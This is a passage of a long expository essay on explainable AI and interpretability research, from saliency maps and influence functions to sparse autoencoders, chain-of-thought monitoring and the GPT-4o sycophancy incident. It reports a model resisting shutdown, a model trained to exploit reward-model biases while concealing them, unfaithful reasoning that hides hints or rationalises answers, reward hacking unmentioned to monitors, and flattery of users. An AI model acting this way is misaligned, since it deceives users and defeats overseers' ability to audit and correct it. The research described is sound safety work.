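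This is good evidence that an explanation can expose an obvious flaw. But the same students answered the same questions twice, with no comparison group, and some may have become more suspicious because they were asked again. The model was also deliberately made bad, so less trust was always the right response, and the experiment could not show whether explanations help people trust a good model.

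Daniel Weld of the University of Washington described the same kind of flaw in an interview for *Explainable AI* (Davey, 2017). A model that has seen only brown and black dogs may be certain that a white dog is not a dog. He hoped that people could question a machine as a teacher questions a student, find the mistake in its reasoning and correct it. He called understanding and trusting machines "the key problem to solve" in AI safety. Weld had received $200,000 in the 2015 round for a different subject, teaching planning programs to avoid harmful side effects (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Daniel Weld*).

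Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that much of the field judged explanations by the rule "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three grades of evaluation:

| Grade | Who takes part | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing their real work | Whether, for example, doctors diagnose better |
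| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simplified task | Whether, for example, they can predict the model's output |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A stand-in for clarity, such as the depth of a decision tree |

The robot team's word counts belong to the lowest grade, and LIME's tests with students and online workers belong to the middle one. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the lowest grade was most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the stand-in measure captured something useful. They set a demanding standard for the highest grade, wanting researchers to compare a machine's explanations with those that one person gives another.

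Doshi-Velez and Kim also asked when people need explanations. A machine that sorts letters by postal code doesn't need to explain its decisions, because its mistakes do little harm. Aircraft collision avoidance systems don't need to either, because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly. Explanations matter when people cannot write down everything they want from a system, such as every form of discrimination that a lender should avoid. This is the validity problem from the 2015 agenda, so explanation and preference learning partly address the same problem.

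A good test should also measure how much accuracy people would trade for an explanation. *HIVE* (2021), a study of visual explanations, first shows people one correct and one incorrect prediction. It later asks how accurate an unexplained model would have to be before they preferred it to the explained one. The answers can differ with the stakes, since some people would choose accuracy for a risky decision and others would want reasons they could examine.

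### The defence programme and the case for simple models

The largest public effort was the explainable AI programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA wanted new methods that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Appropriate trust is harder to achieve than trust alone, because users should trust a system less when it is about to be wrong.

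DARPA's announcement of the programme included a chart in which the more accurate methods were harder to explain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected that the chart was not based on data and had no units on its axes. She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. The methods her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to understand the model helped far more, because it let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

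Rudin also argued that an explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, people could use it instead. When an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, users cannot tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs accurately and still give false reasons for them. Rudin's example is a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explainer might report that a defendant is predicted to be arrested "because they are black", although the program never uses race. Such an explanation lacks faithfulness, meaning that it does not report what produced the output. Rudin thought journalists at ProPublica had made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions.

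Rudin wanted high-stakes decisions to rest on models simple enough to read. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants have at least one error in their file. She reports that three rules using only age and past crimes predict new arrests as well as COMPAS does. A judge can check the rules by hand, and would see at once that they ignore the seriousness of the present charge, which COMPAS also ignores.

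Rudin also proposed that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects someone's life unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this rule.

Later comparisons partly support her on accuracy. Researchers writing for INSEAD Knowledge compared black boxes with simpler models on nearly 100 standard datasets, in areas such as medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. A simpler model was as accurate on almost 70% of them and less accurate on the rest. Simple models also work best on tables of meaningful facts. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) acknowledges that they may never match neural networks on images and sound, and nobody has a short list of rules that can do what a chat assistant does.

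It is less clear that people understand simple models better. *It's Just Not That Simple*, by Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, tested this for models used in public policy and found that people could understand black boxes with explanations about as well as simple models. More information about a model sometimes confused people and made them do worse. An earlier experiment with 100 participants, reviewed in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), found that longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied. Even a readable model may therefore take too long to read for someone in a hurry.

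Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, respond to the objection that post-hoc explanations are false. They argue that people rely on human experts even though experts' stated reasons often do not match how they reached a judgement, and that scientists learn from simplified models they know are not literally true. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues that if possible error were enough to reject explanations, people would have to stop listening to experts and follow fixed rules.

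The comparison with experts works only in part, because a doctor who gives a tidied-up reason has usually already earned trust through training and a record of past cases. Hatherley and colleagues accept something like this for machines, and would have hospitals combine explanations with information about a system's reliability, training data and known weak points. Rudin's argument still seems stronger for a court that has a three-rule model available. For a chest X-ray, the practical choice is between a black box with an explanation and one without, so the important question is whether the explanation improves the decision.

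### Persuading and informing

Hatherley and colleagues cite studies with mixed results. Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that explanations offering no insight into a recommendation could produce about as much reported trust as real ones. Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not stop people from following machines uncritically, and in some cases made the problem worse. Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that people given explanations sometimes performed worse than people given none. But Wang and Yin (2021) found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that they sometimes reduced overreliance.

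These results conflict less if we separate how explanations affect trust from how they affect judgement. A persuasive explanation makes a doctor accept more of a machine's advice, whether good or bad, while an informative one helps her tell good advice from bad.

| Explanation | Good advice she follows | Bad advice she follows | Right decisions if the machine is right 80 times | Right decisions if it is right 40 times |
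|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 62 | 46 |
| Persuasive | 90% | 90% | 74 | 42 |
| Informative | 90% | 50% | 82 | 66 |

The persuasive explanation improves her results with the better machine because that machine is usually right. But it can't raise them above 80, the machine's own result, because at most it makes her accept everything the machine decides. With the worse machine, it makes her results worse. The informative explanation improves her results with both machines, and it is the only one that raises them above 80.

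Researchers cannot distinguish these effects by asking people how much they trust a system, or by testing only a reliable system. They have to record separately how people respond to right and wrong advice. Hatherley and colleagues report that Senoner and colleagues (2024) did this with radiologists looking for lung lesions. Highlighting the parts of an X-ray that had influenced the machine made the radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate than with the black box alone. They followed the machine more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong.

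The radiologists could check the explanation against what they knew, so they could see the mistake if the machine highlighted a patch of healthy lung. LIME's students could likewise see that snow was a bad reason to call an animal a wolf. A patient, or a clerk reading a list of weighted details, often has no such check and may judge the explanation by whether it sounds reasonable. This probably accounts for some of the disagreement between studies, though none was designed to test it. Expertise is not always enough, since Adebayo and colleagues (2022) found that explanations may fail to reveal that a model relies on a misleading pattern.

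People can also be too ready to accept any reason. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* describes a well-known experiment in which an empty reason persuaded people to let somebody go ahead of them at a photocopier. But in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), a study with software that recognises activities in videos, inaccurate explanations could lead to mistrust, worse performance and a poor understanding of the system. Viewers may have noticed errors more easily in this study because they could watch the video themselves.

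Explanations in ordinary language make the same problem worse. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that non-experts dislike fixed charts and would like to ask questions in conversation, much as Veloso and Weld had hoped. Language models can now hold that conversation, but they can also produce a fluent reason for almost any answer. In Thaman's tests, the models usually gave such reasons even for their shortcuts. Readers who cannot check the work can judge these reasons by little more than how well they are written.

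## Experiments on the inside of models and on the reasons they state

Even when people cannot check a model's answer, they can check whether an explanation depends on the model. If researchers change the model and the explanation stays the same, it cannot have described how the model worked. Tests like this led many researchers to move from the problem LIME addressed, which was what reason to give a user, to interpretability, which studies what the model is computing. Researchers now also use these tests on the reasons that language models write out for their own answers.

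### Heat maps of a scrambled network

Many explanations of image recognition are heat maps, also called saliency maps, which colour the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The simplest method uses the gradient, a measure of how much the model's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's learned settings with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the maps each time. The randomised network could no longer recognise anything, so a useful map should have changed a great deal.

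The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same picture throughout. Their maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of the object, which an edge detector also does without a trained model or training data.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. If a map of a medical scan stays the same when the diagnoses in the training data are random, it cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

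Some methods multiply the gradient by the brightness of each pixel, which can make their maps misleading. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has brightness 0, so it scores 0 whatever the network's settings are. All the colour in the map therefore falls on the digit, even when the settings are random. Adebayo and colleagues found that the signs of the scores changed almost at once when they scrambled the network, but a person looking at the map could still make out the object.

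*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of these tests depend on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed. Failing a test on a task is still a good reason to reject a method for that task, but passing is weaker evidence because nobody has a correct map to check the method's output against.

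### Tracing a prediction to the training data

Percy Liang used part of his 2015 grant to study where a model's behaviour comes from. He later told Marquart (2018), in *Transparent and Interpretable AI*, that average accuracy was a poor measure of safety, and asked, "what is one to do with an 80 percent reliable system?" One way to study where a prediction comes from is to ask how it would change if a particular example were left out of training. Retraining the model without each example in turn would answer this, but it takes far too long.

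Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. With n training examples, removing example z changes the model's error on a test case by approximately

(1/n) × g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_z lists how the error on z would change if each of the model's settings moved slightly, and g_test does the same for the test case. H measures how strongly the full training data constrain the settings. An example has a large influence if it strongly affects settings that the other examples constrain only weakly and that matter for the test case.

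In a very simple model, the approximation gets closer as the number of training records grows. Suppose the model predicts that every patient will stay in hospital for the average time in its training records. It has ten records with an average of 5 days, and one of them is a stay of 14 days. The method estimates that removing that record would lower the prediction by (14 − 5)/10 = 0.9 days. Retraining on the other nine gives an average of 4 days, so the true drop is 1 day. With 1,000 records and the same average, the estimate and the true drop would both be about 0.009 days.

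Koh and Liang tried the method on a model that predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom three had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. The cause was hard to see from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 patient details had larger weights than being a child. The influence method identified the four children, each of whom had 30 to 40 times as much influence on a mistaken prediction as the next most influential patient.

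The method can also help an attacker. Koh and Liang used it on a model that told dogs from fish, changing single training images in ways that people could not see. When they targeted each test image separately, changing one of the 1,800 training images was enough to reverse the model's answer on 57% of the test images it had classified correctly.

The mathematics assumes that training has found the single best settings and that small changes to the data lead to small changes in the model. The first assumption is usually false for neural networks, but in one of Koh and Liang's tests on a small network, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.86. They left open how to estimate the effects of larger changes to the data, such as removing all the patients from one hospital.

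Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found a faster way to approximate the Hessian matrix H and applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 300 million for the largest model previously studied this way. In one example, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts only shared words with this answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, they included a science fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

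This suggests that the larger model drew on a theme rather than copying a passage. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that their estimates poorly match the effects of full retraining, that they searched only part of the training data, and that they did not cover the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. One reason they gave is that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour.

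*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested the method by retraining small language models without selected training data. One test removed sentences with words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". The model trained on everything preferred the correct sentence to "I'm playing anymore" and similar errors 86% of the time. The model trained without the removed sentences did so 54% of the time, close to chance. The full model had therefore learned the rule from those sentences, and a good influence method should find them.

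| What the model learned | Share of the ten top-ranked examples that contained it, at best |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Words that need a negative | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, such as the capital of France | 35% |

An ordinary keyword search did better on "himself", where all its top results contained the pattern, but worse on the other three. Examples counted as misses are often still relevant, since "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". For facts, two thirds of the top examples in the models trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France. Sindlinger and colleagues ran each training only once and used models far smaller than current ones. Their results support using the method to suggest which data to look at, but not using it to decide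 who deserves payment or blame for an answer.

### Separating features

Influence functions connect a model's answer to its training data but don't show the steps the model takes to reach that answer. Those steps are hard to read from the neurons, the units in a network that each hold one number while it processes an input, because most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens partly because of superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

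Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. The network can give each concept its own pair of values: (1, 0) for Texas, (−0.5, 0.87) for rhyme and (−0.5, −0.87) for anger. The first neuron responds to all three, so its value alone is ambiguous. To score a concept, a researcher multiplies each neuron's value by the concept's value for that neuron, adds the two products and treats a negative result as 0. If only Texas is present, Texas scores 1 and the others score 0. If Texas and rhyme are both present, each scores 0.5. If all three are present, their values cancel out and every score is 0. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once.

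A real network doesn't come with a list of concepts and their values, so researchers train a second network to find them. A sparse autoencoder turns the neurons' values into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the original values from that list. Training minimises

(rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of all feature values)

The second term penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most features are therefore zero on any given text, and the nonzero ones often correspond to something a person can name. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

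### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models at the time. Their tool was a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reproduces what the neurons compute instead of their values. They then drew attribution graphs, which show how features affect each other and the output on one particular input. The procedure has four steps:

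1. Replace the neurons with features, and add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
2. Calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers later features and the final answer.
3. Remove the connections that matter little, and group features with similar meanings.
4. Go back to the original model, suppress or swap a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

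One input was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. The graph contained features for Dallas that activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both routes.

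Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, it named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the features for "capital", it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. These results are good evidence that the model used an intermediate step for the state, because changing that step changed the answer in the expected way.

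With this method, the researchers also found the model planning ahead in verse. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the next line. Replacing them with features for another word made the model write a line that led to that word. When the researchers put in features for "rabbit" or "green" across 25 poems, the lines ended in the chosen word 70% of the time.

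These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and even those graphs covered only a small part of what the model did. The method also takes the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, as given. A one-week project, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, showed another problem in a small artificial model with known workings. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same answers. In the Dallas example, such an error would remove the Texas step from the graph, so the swap tests on the original model matter more than the graph.

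### The search for a planted objective

In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such tools help people find something they don't already know. They trained a model on invented documents about biases in reward models, then rewarded it for exploiting some of these biases. The model also began to exploit biases that appeared only in the documents, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. They also penalised it during training for mentioning the biases, so asking it about its motives was of little use.

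Four teams then looked for the hidden objective. Three of them found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. This result is useful for deciding what access an outside auditor needs, although one game with four teams cannot show how often audits succeed.

The contribution of the sparse autoencoders is less clear. Marks later wrote that simply searching the training data by meaning had also worked well, and that the data were easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. This search may have been unusually effective because the game's documents described the biases that the model exploited, and nobody writes such documents for an objective that arises by accident.

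Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same kind of model, already knowing what to look for. A feature for the reward models' biases was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one of 100 when they removed the dialogue format. Suppressing the group of bias features cut the probability that the model would start an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The model had thus connected the biases with its role as an assistant in general, and outsiders could not have learned this from its answers about itself.

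### Where simpler tools did better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published less encouraging results in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that if sparse autoencoders were a real advance, they should help with some task that people already cared about. As their test, the team chose detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

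They compared the features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal values, with the weights fitted to labelled examples. Fitting the probe doesn't require knowing what the values mean. They expected features to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector that relied on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They trained on about 4,000 examples and tested on 3,850 others, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

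The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used one feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of request and clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder seems to have lost useful information, because a probe trained on its rebuilt values also did worse than one trained on the originals.

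Smith and colleagues decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They still found the autoencoders useful for exploration. For example, the features had revealed that harmful and harmless requests in the training data differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could also detect such accidental patterns.

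Marks objected that the test was a poor measure of whether sparse autoencoders find the right concepts. He argued that even a perfect set of features might not beat a probe, because the probe is trained on labelled examples of exactly what it has to detect. He thought interpretability was more valuable where nobody can collect such labels, for instance to distinguish a model that reports what it takes to be true from one that reports what it expects people to believe. The objection is reasonable, but the tools still lack a demonstration on the tasks that would justify them. The test was also one of several failures that had led Smith and colleagues to change course.

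*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from a 2026 machine learning conference, avoided this dispute by testing autoencoders on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A developer who looked only at reconstruction error would have thought they worked reasonably well. Real language models may differ from the artificial data, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

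Work on attribution graphs has continued alongside these criticisms. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups have together replicated and extended the method.

### Hints that models did not mention

Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. This seems to be the most convenient kind of explanation, since anyone can read it. To test whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer, researchers introduce something that influences the answer and check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

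In one version of a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question and wrote plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) groups this study with a 2025 one by Chen and colleagues, who tested newer models that produce long reasoning before each answer. Chen's team used six kinds of hint and found that the rate at which models mentioned a hint they had used was often below 20%.

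The score depends on how researchers set up the test. *CRoS* (2026) describes one careful design:

1. Choose questions that the model answers correctly without help.
2. Add a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to that wrong answer.
4. Count how many of these have written reasoning that acknowledges the hint's influence.

Suppose the model answers 700 questions correctly, and the hint makes it change its answer on 200 of them. If the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning in 30 of those cases, the score is 30/200, or 15%. The other 500 questions do not count because the hint had no visible effect on the answers. *CRoS* uses questions without multiple-choice options, since a model choosing among four options could pick the hinted answer by chance.

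Other researchers use different hints. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) adds "I think the answer is [the right answer] but I'm not sure" to questions that the model had got wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the results depend on how and where the hint appears. Each score therefore depends on both the model and the type of hint, so comparing scores from different studies can be misleading.

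Attribution graphs can show when a model's account of its own reasoning is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and then asked how it had done so. It described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The graph showed two parallel calculations, one estimating that the sum was near 92 and the other working out that it ended in 5.

In another case, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, by 5. The user mentioned that they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated the value. According to the graph, it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4 and 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8, and when they suggested a different result, its reasoning led to that result instead. On the square root of 0.64,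 which the model can calculate, its answer stayed the same whatever the user suggested.

### Reading reasoning as a safety measure

These failures come from tasks that the model could complete, or seem to complete, without writing anything down. Adopting a hint takes little computation, so the written reasoning plays little part in it. But on a long task, a model may be unable to plan 30 steps without writing them out, and then its text is part of the computation.

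Researchers from several AI companies and institutes based a joint paper on this in 2025, *Chain of thought monitorability*, subtitled "a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety". They proposed that developers read models' reasoning for signs of bad intentions, by machine if necessary. They called the opportunity fragile because later models may reason without text, or may learn in training to write harmless-looking text. Developers can teach a model to hide its intentions in this way if they penalise it for suspicious reasoning, and the same risk arises when they punish only the cheating that a monitor catches.

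Later evidence partly supports the distinction between easy and hard tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and a 2026 study that found models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the written reasoning and checks whether the model's continuation follows them. If it does, the text is affecting the answer; otherwise, the text may be decoration. The paper's review of earlier work concludes that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others but far from perfect.

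Low faithfulness is less of a problem for detecting repeated cheating than for deciding whether to trust a single answer. If a model's reasoning reveals cheating in 20% of the cases where it occurs, a monitor that reads the reasoning misses any one case with probability 0.8. It misses all of ten independent cases with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it detects the cheating at least once about 89% of the time. This calculation fails if the cases are not independent. For example, if the reasoning never mentions one type of shortcut, the monitor will miss that shortcut however often the model uses it.

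Chen and colleagues report a similar finding in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). The models they studied exploited flaws in the scoring without mentioning it, although nobody had trained them against a monitor. Reinforcement learning on results improved faithfulness at first and then stopped helping. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out. Suspicious reasoning is therefore worth investigating, but its absence is weak evidence of safety.

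*CRoS* reports that training can make written reasoning both more accurate and more faithful. It is uncertain whether this holds outside the experiment, because the faithfulness test relies on hints that the researchers planted. They therefore know what the honest reason would be in each case, while a developer monitoring a released model does not.

### Interventions and user studies

In an intervention, researchers change the model, its training or its input and measure the effect, while in a user study they change what people see and measure their decisions. The same explanation can do well in one kind of experiment and badly in the other.

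| Experiment | What researchers change | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation check | The model's settings | Whether the explanation depends on the model | Whether an explanation that passes is right |
| Retraining on filtered data | The training data | Whether a behaviour came from that data | How the model produces the behaviour |
| Feature swap | One part of the computation | Whether that part affects the answer | What happens on other inputs |
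| Planted hint | The question | Whether written reasons omit a known influence | Influences that nobody planted |
| User study | What people see | Whether people decide better | Whether the explanation is true |

Guided Backpropagation would probably do well in a careless user study. If a network correctly recognises a bird and the map outlines the bird, viewers have good reason to be satisfied. They never see a network with random settings, so they could not tell that its map would look the same. A user study could expose the problem only if it included cases where the network is wrong.

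The Dallas experiment, by contrast, gives strong evidence about one cause of one answer, but it did not test whether the graph helps people make better decisions. Lindsey and colleagues say their interface for exploring the graphs takes some time to learn, which makes it unsuitable for a patient or a loan applicant. The finding that radiologists became more accurate with highlighted X-rays is better evidence of practical benefit, although it cannot show on its own that the highlights were faithful to the model.

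How much faithfulness matters depends on who uses the explanation. A radiologist can check a highlighted patch herself, but an auditor looking for a hidden objective has nothing to compare the explanation with, so a false one could lead her to approve a dangerous model. The auditing game is valuable because Marks and colleagues had planted the objective and knew the truth about the model, so they could test whether the teams were able to find it with the tools they had.

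## What deployed assistants and feeds show about learned preferences

Unlike Marks and colleagues in the auditing game, people who study a released product have no known answer to check their findings against. Outsiders can still compare what a product gives people with what those people say they want, and companies can search their own records after something goes wrong. Researchers have audited a social media feed that ranked posts by people's reactions, and AI companies have publicly described failures in assistants they had trained partly on people's approval.

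### A feed ranked by reactions

Social media companies were learning preferences from behaviour years before chat assistants became popular. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, used a program that predicted ten kinds of reaction to each post, including whether the user would repost it, reply to it, watch its video or stay on it for at least two minutes. This approach treats a reaction as a sign that the user wanted to see the post, or in economists' terms, as a revealed preference.

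Suppose a woman replies to one in five posts that insult the party she votes for, and to one in fifty of her friends' holiday photos. A program that ranks posts by predicted replies will show her the insults first, even if she wishes she had never seen them. Like Alice's visit to the doughnut shop, her replies mislead an observer who assumes that people's errors are only random.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared each user's ranked feed with the latest posts from the accounts that user followed. They needed this comparison to judge the effect of the ranking, because a feed may be angry only because the user chose to follow angry people. One of the team, Anca Dragan, had also worked on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

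Over two weeks in February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter would have shown each user and covered the page so the user couldn't see them yet. The team also collected the ten latest posts from the accounts the user followed. Participants then read all the posts in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If a post was political, they also rated its leaning, its hostility and its effect on their opinion of each political side. The team had registered its main hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, so it could not choose the most striking comparisons afterwards.

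| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with latest posts, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political opponent | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Whether users wanted posts like these | +0.06 |
| Whether users wanted posts like these, political posts only | −0.18 |

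A standard deviation measures how much ratings vary from post to post. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average ranked post angrier than about 68% of the latest posts, and a difference of 0.06 would make it more welcome than about 52% of them. The ranked posts were therefore a good deal angrier but only slightly more welcome, and users liked the political ones less.

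Milli and colleagues found that readers of Twitter's ranked feed reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. They had expected the feed to leave readers happier and less angry, since companies keep the rankings that bring people back. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so anyone going by behaviour would have concluded that it served them better.

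Asking people what they want creates a different problem. Milli and colleagues built a third feed by scoring each of the roughly 20 posts 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and keeping the best ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it removed posts by the user's political opponents and posts that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common. When the team broke ties in favour of posts without such hostility, the attacks became much rarer and the feed did not become more one-sided. That rule is a judgement about what is good for everyone, which cannot be derived from one user's clicks or stated wishes.

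The audit covers one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The third feed also drew on only about 20 posts, half of which Twitter's program had picked. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents. Their study is therefore good evidence that the program chose angrier posts than users wanted, but weak evidence that it made the country more divided. But people often follow accounts that a ranking has already shown them, so the ranking probably had some influence on the latest posts too.

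### Flattery in GPT-4o

Assistants can learn from approval more directly, because users can rate each answer. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

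OpenAI had trained the model on example answers and then with reinforcement learning, combining several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

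A simple calculation with invented scores and weights shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about putting her savings into a friend's business, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one.

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with weights of 80% and 20% | Total with weights of 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

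The flattering answer gets a higher reward once the weight of the main signal falls below two thirds. This can happen even if the developer never intends to reward flattery, and each signal may be reasonable by itself, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's behaviour. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and its safety tests mostly dealt with malicious users. In a trial with a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

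The trial with users was a weak check because, like the new reward signal, it largely measured whether people approved of an answer soon after reading it. For the same reason, the scores from Gao and colleagues' small reward models were a poor measure of whether training against those models had worked. The testers' unease was vague, but it did not depend on the reward signal.

By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem in its monitoring and in users' feedback. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

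OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison quoted this explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and called it "relatively thin". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* added that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit all of them. That is true but does little to explain the sycophancy, because users had approved of answers that could be bad for them. People who can choose a personality may choose the flattering one.

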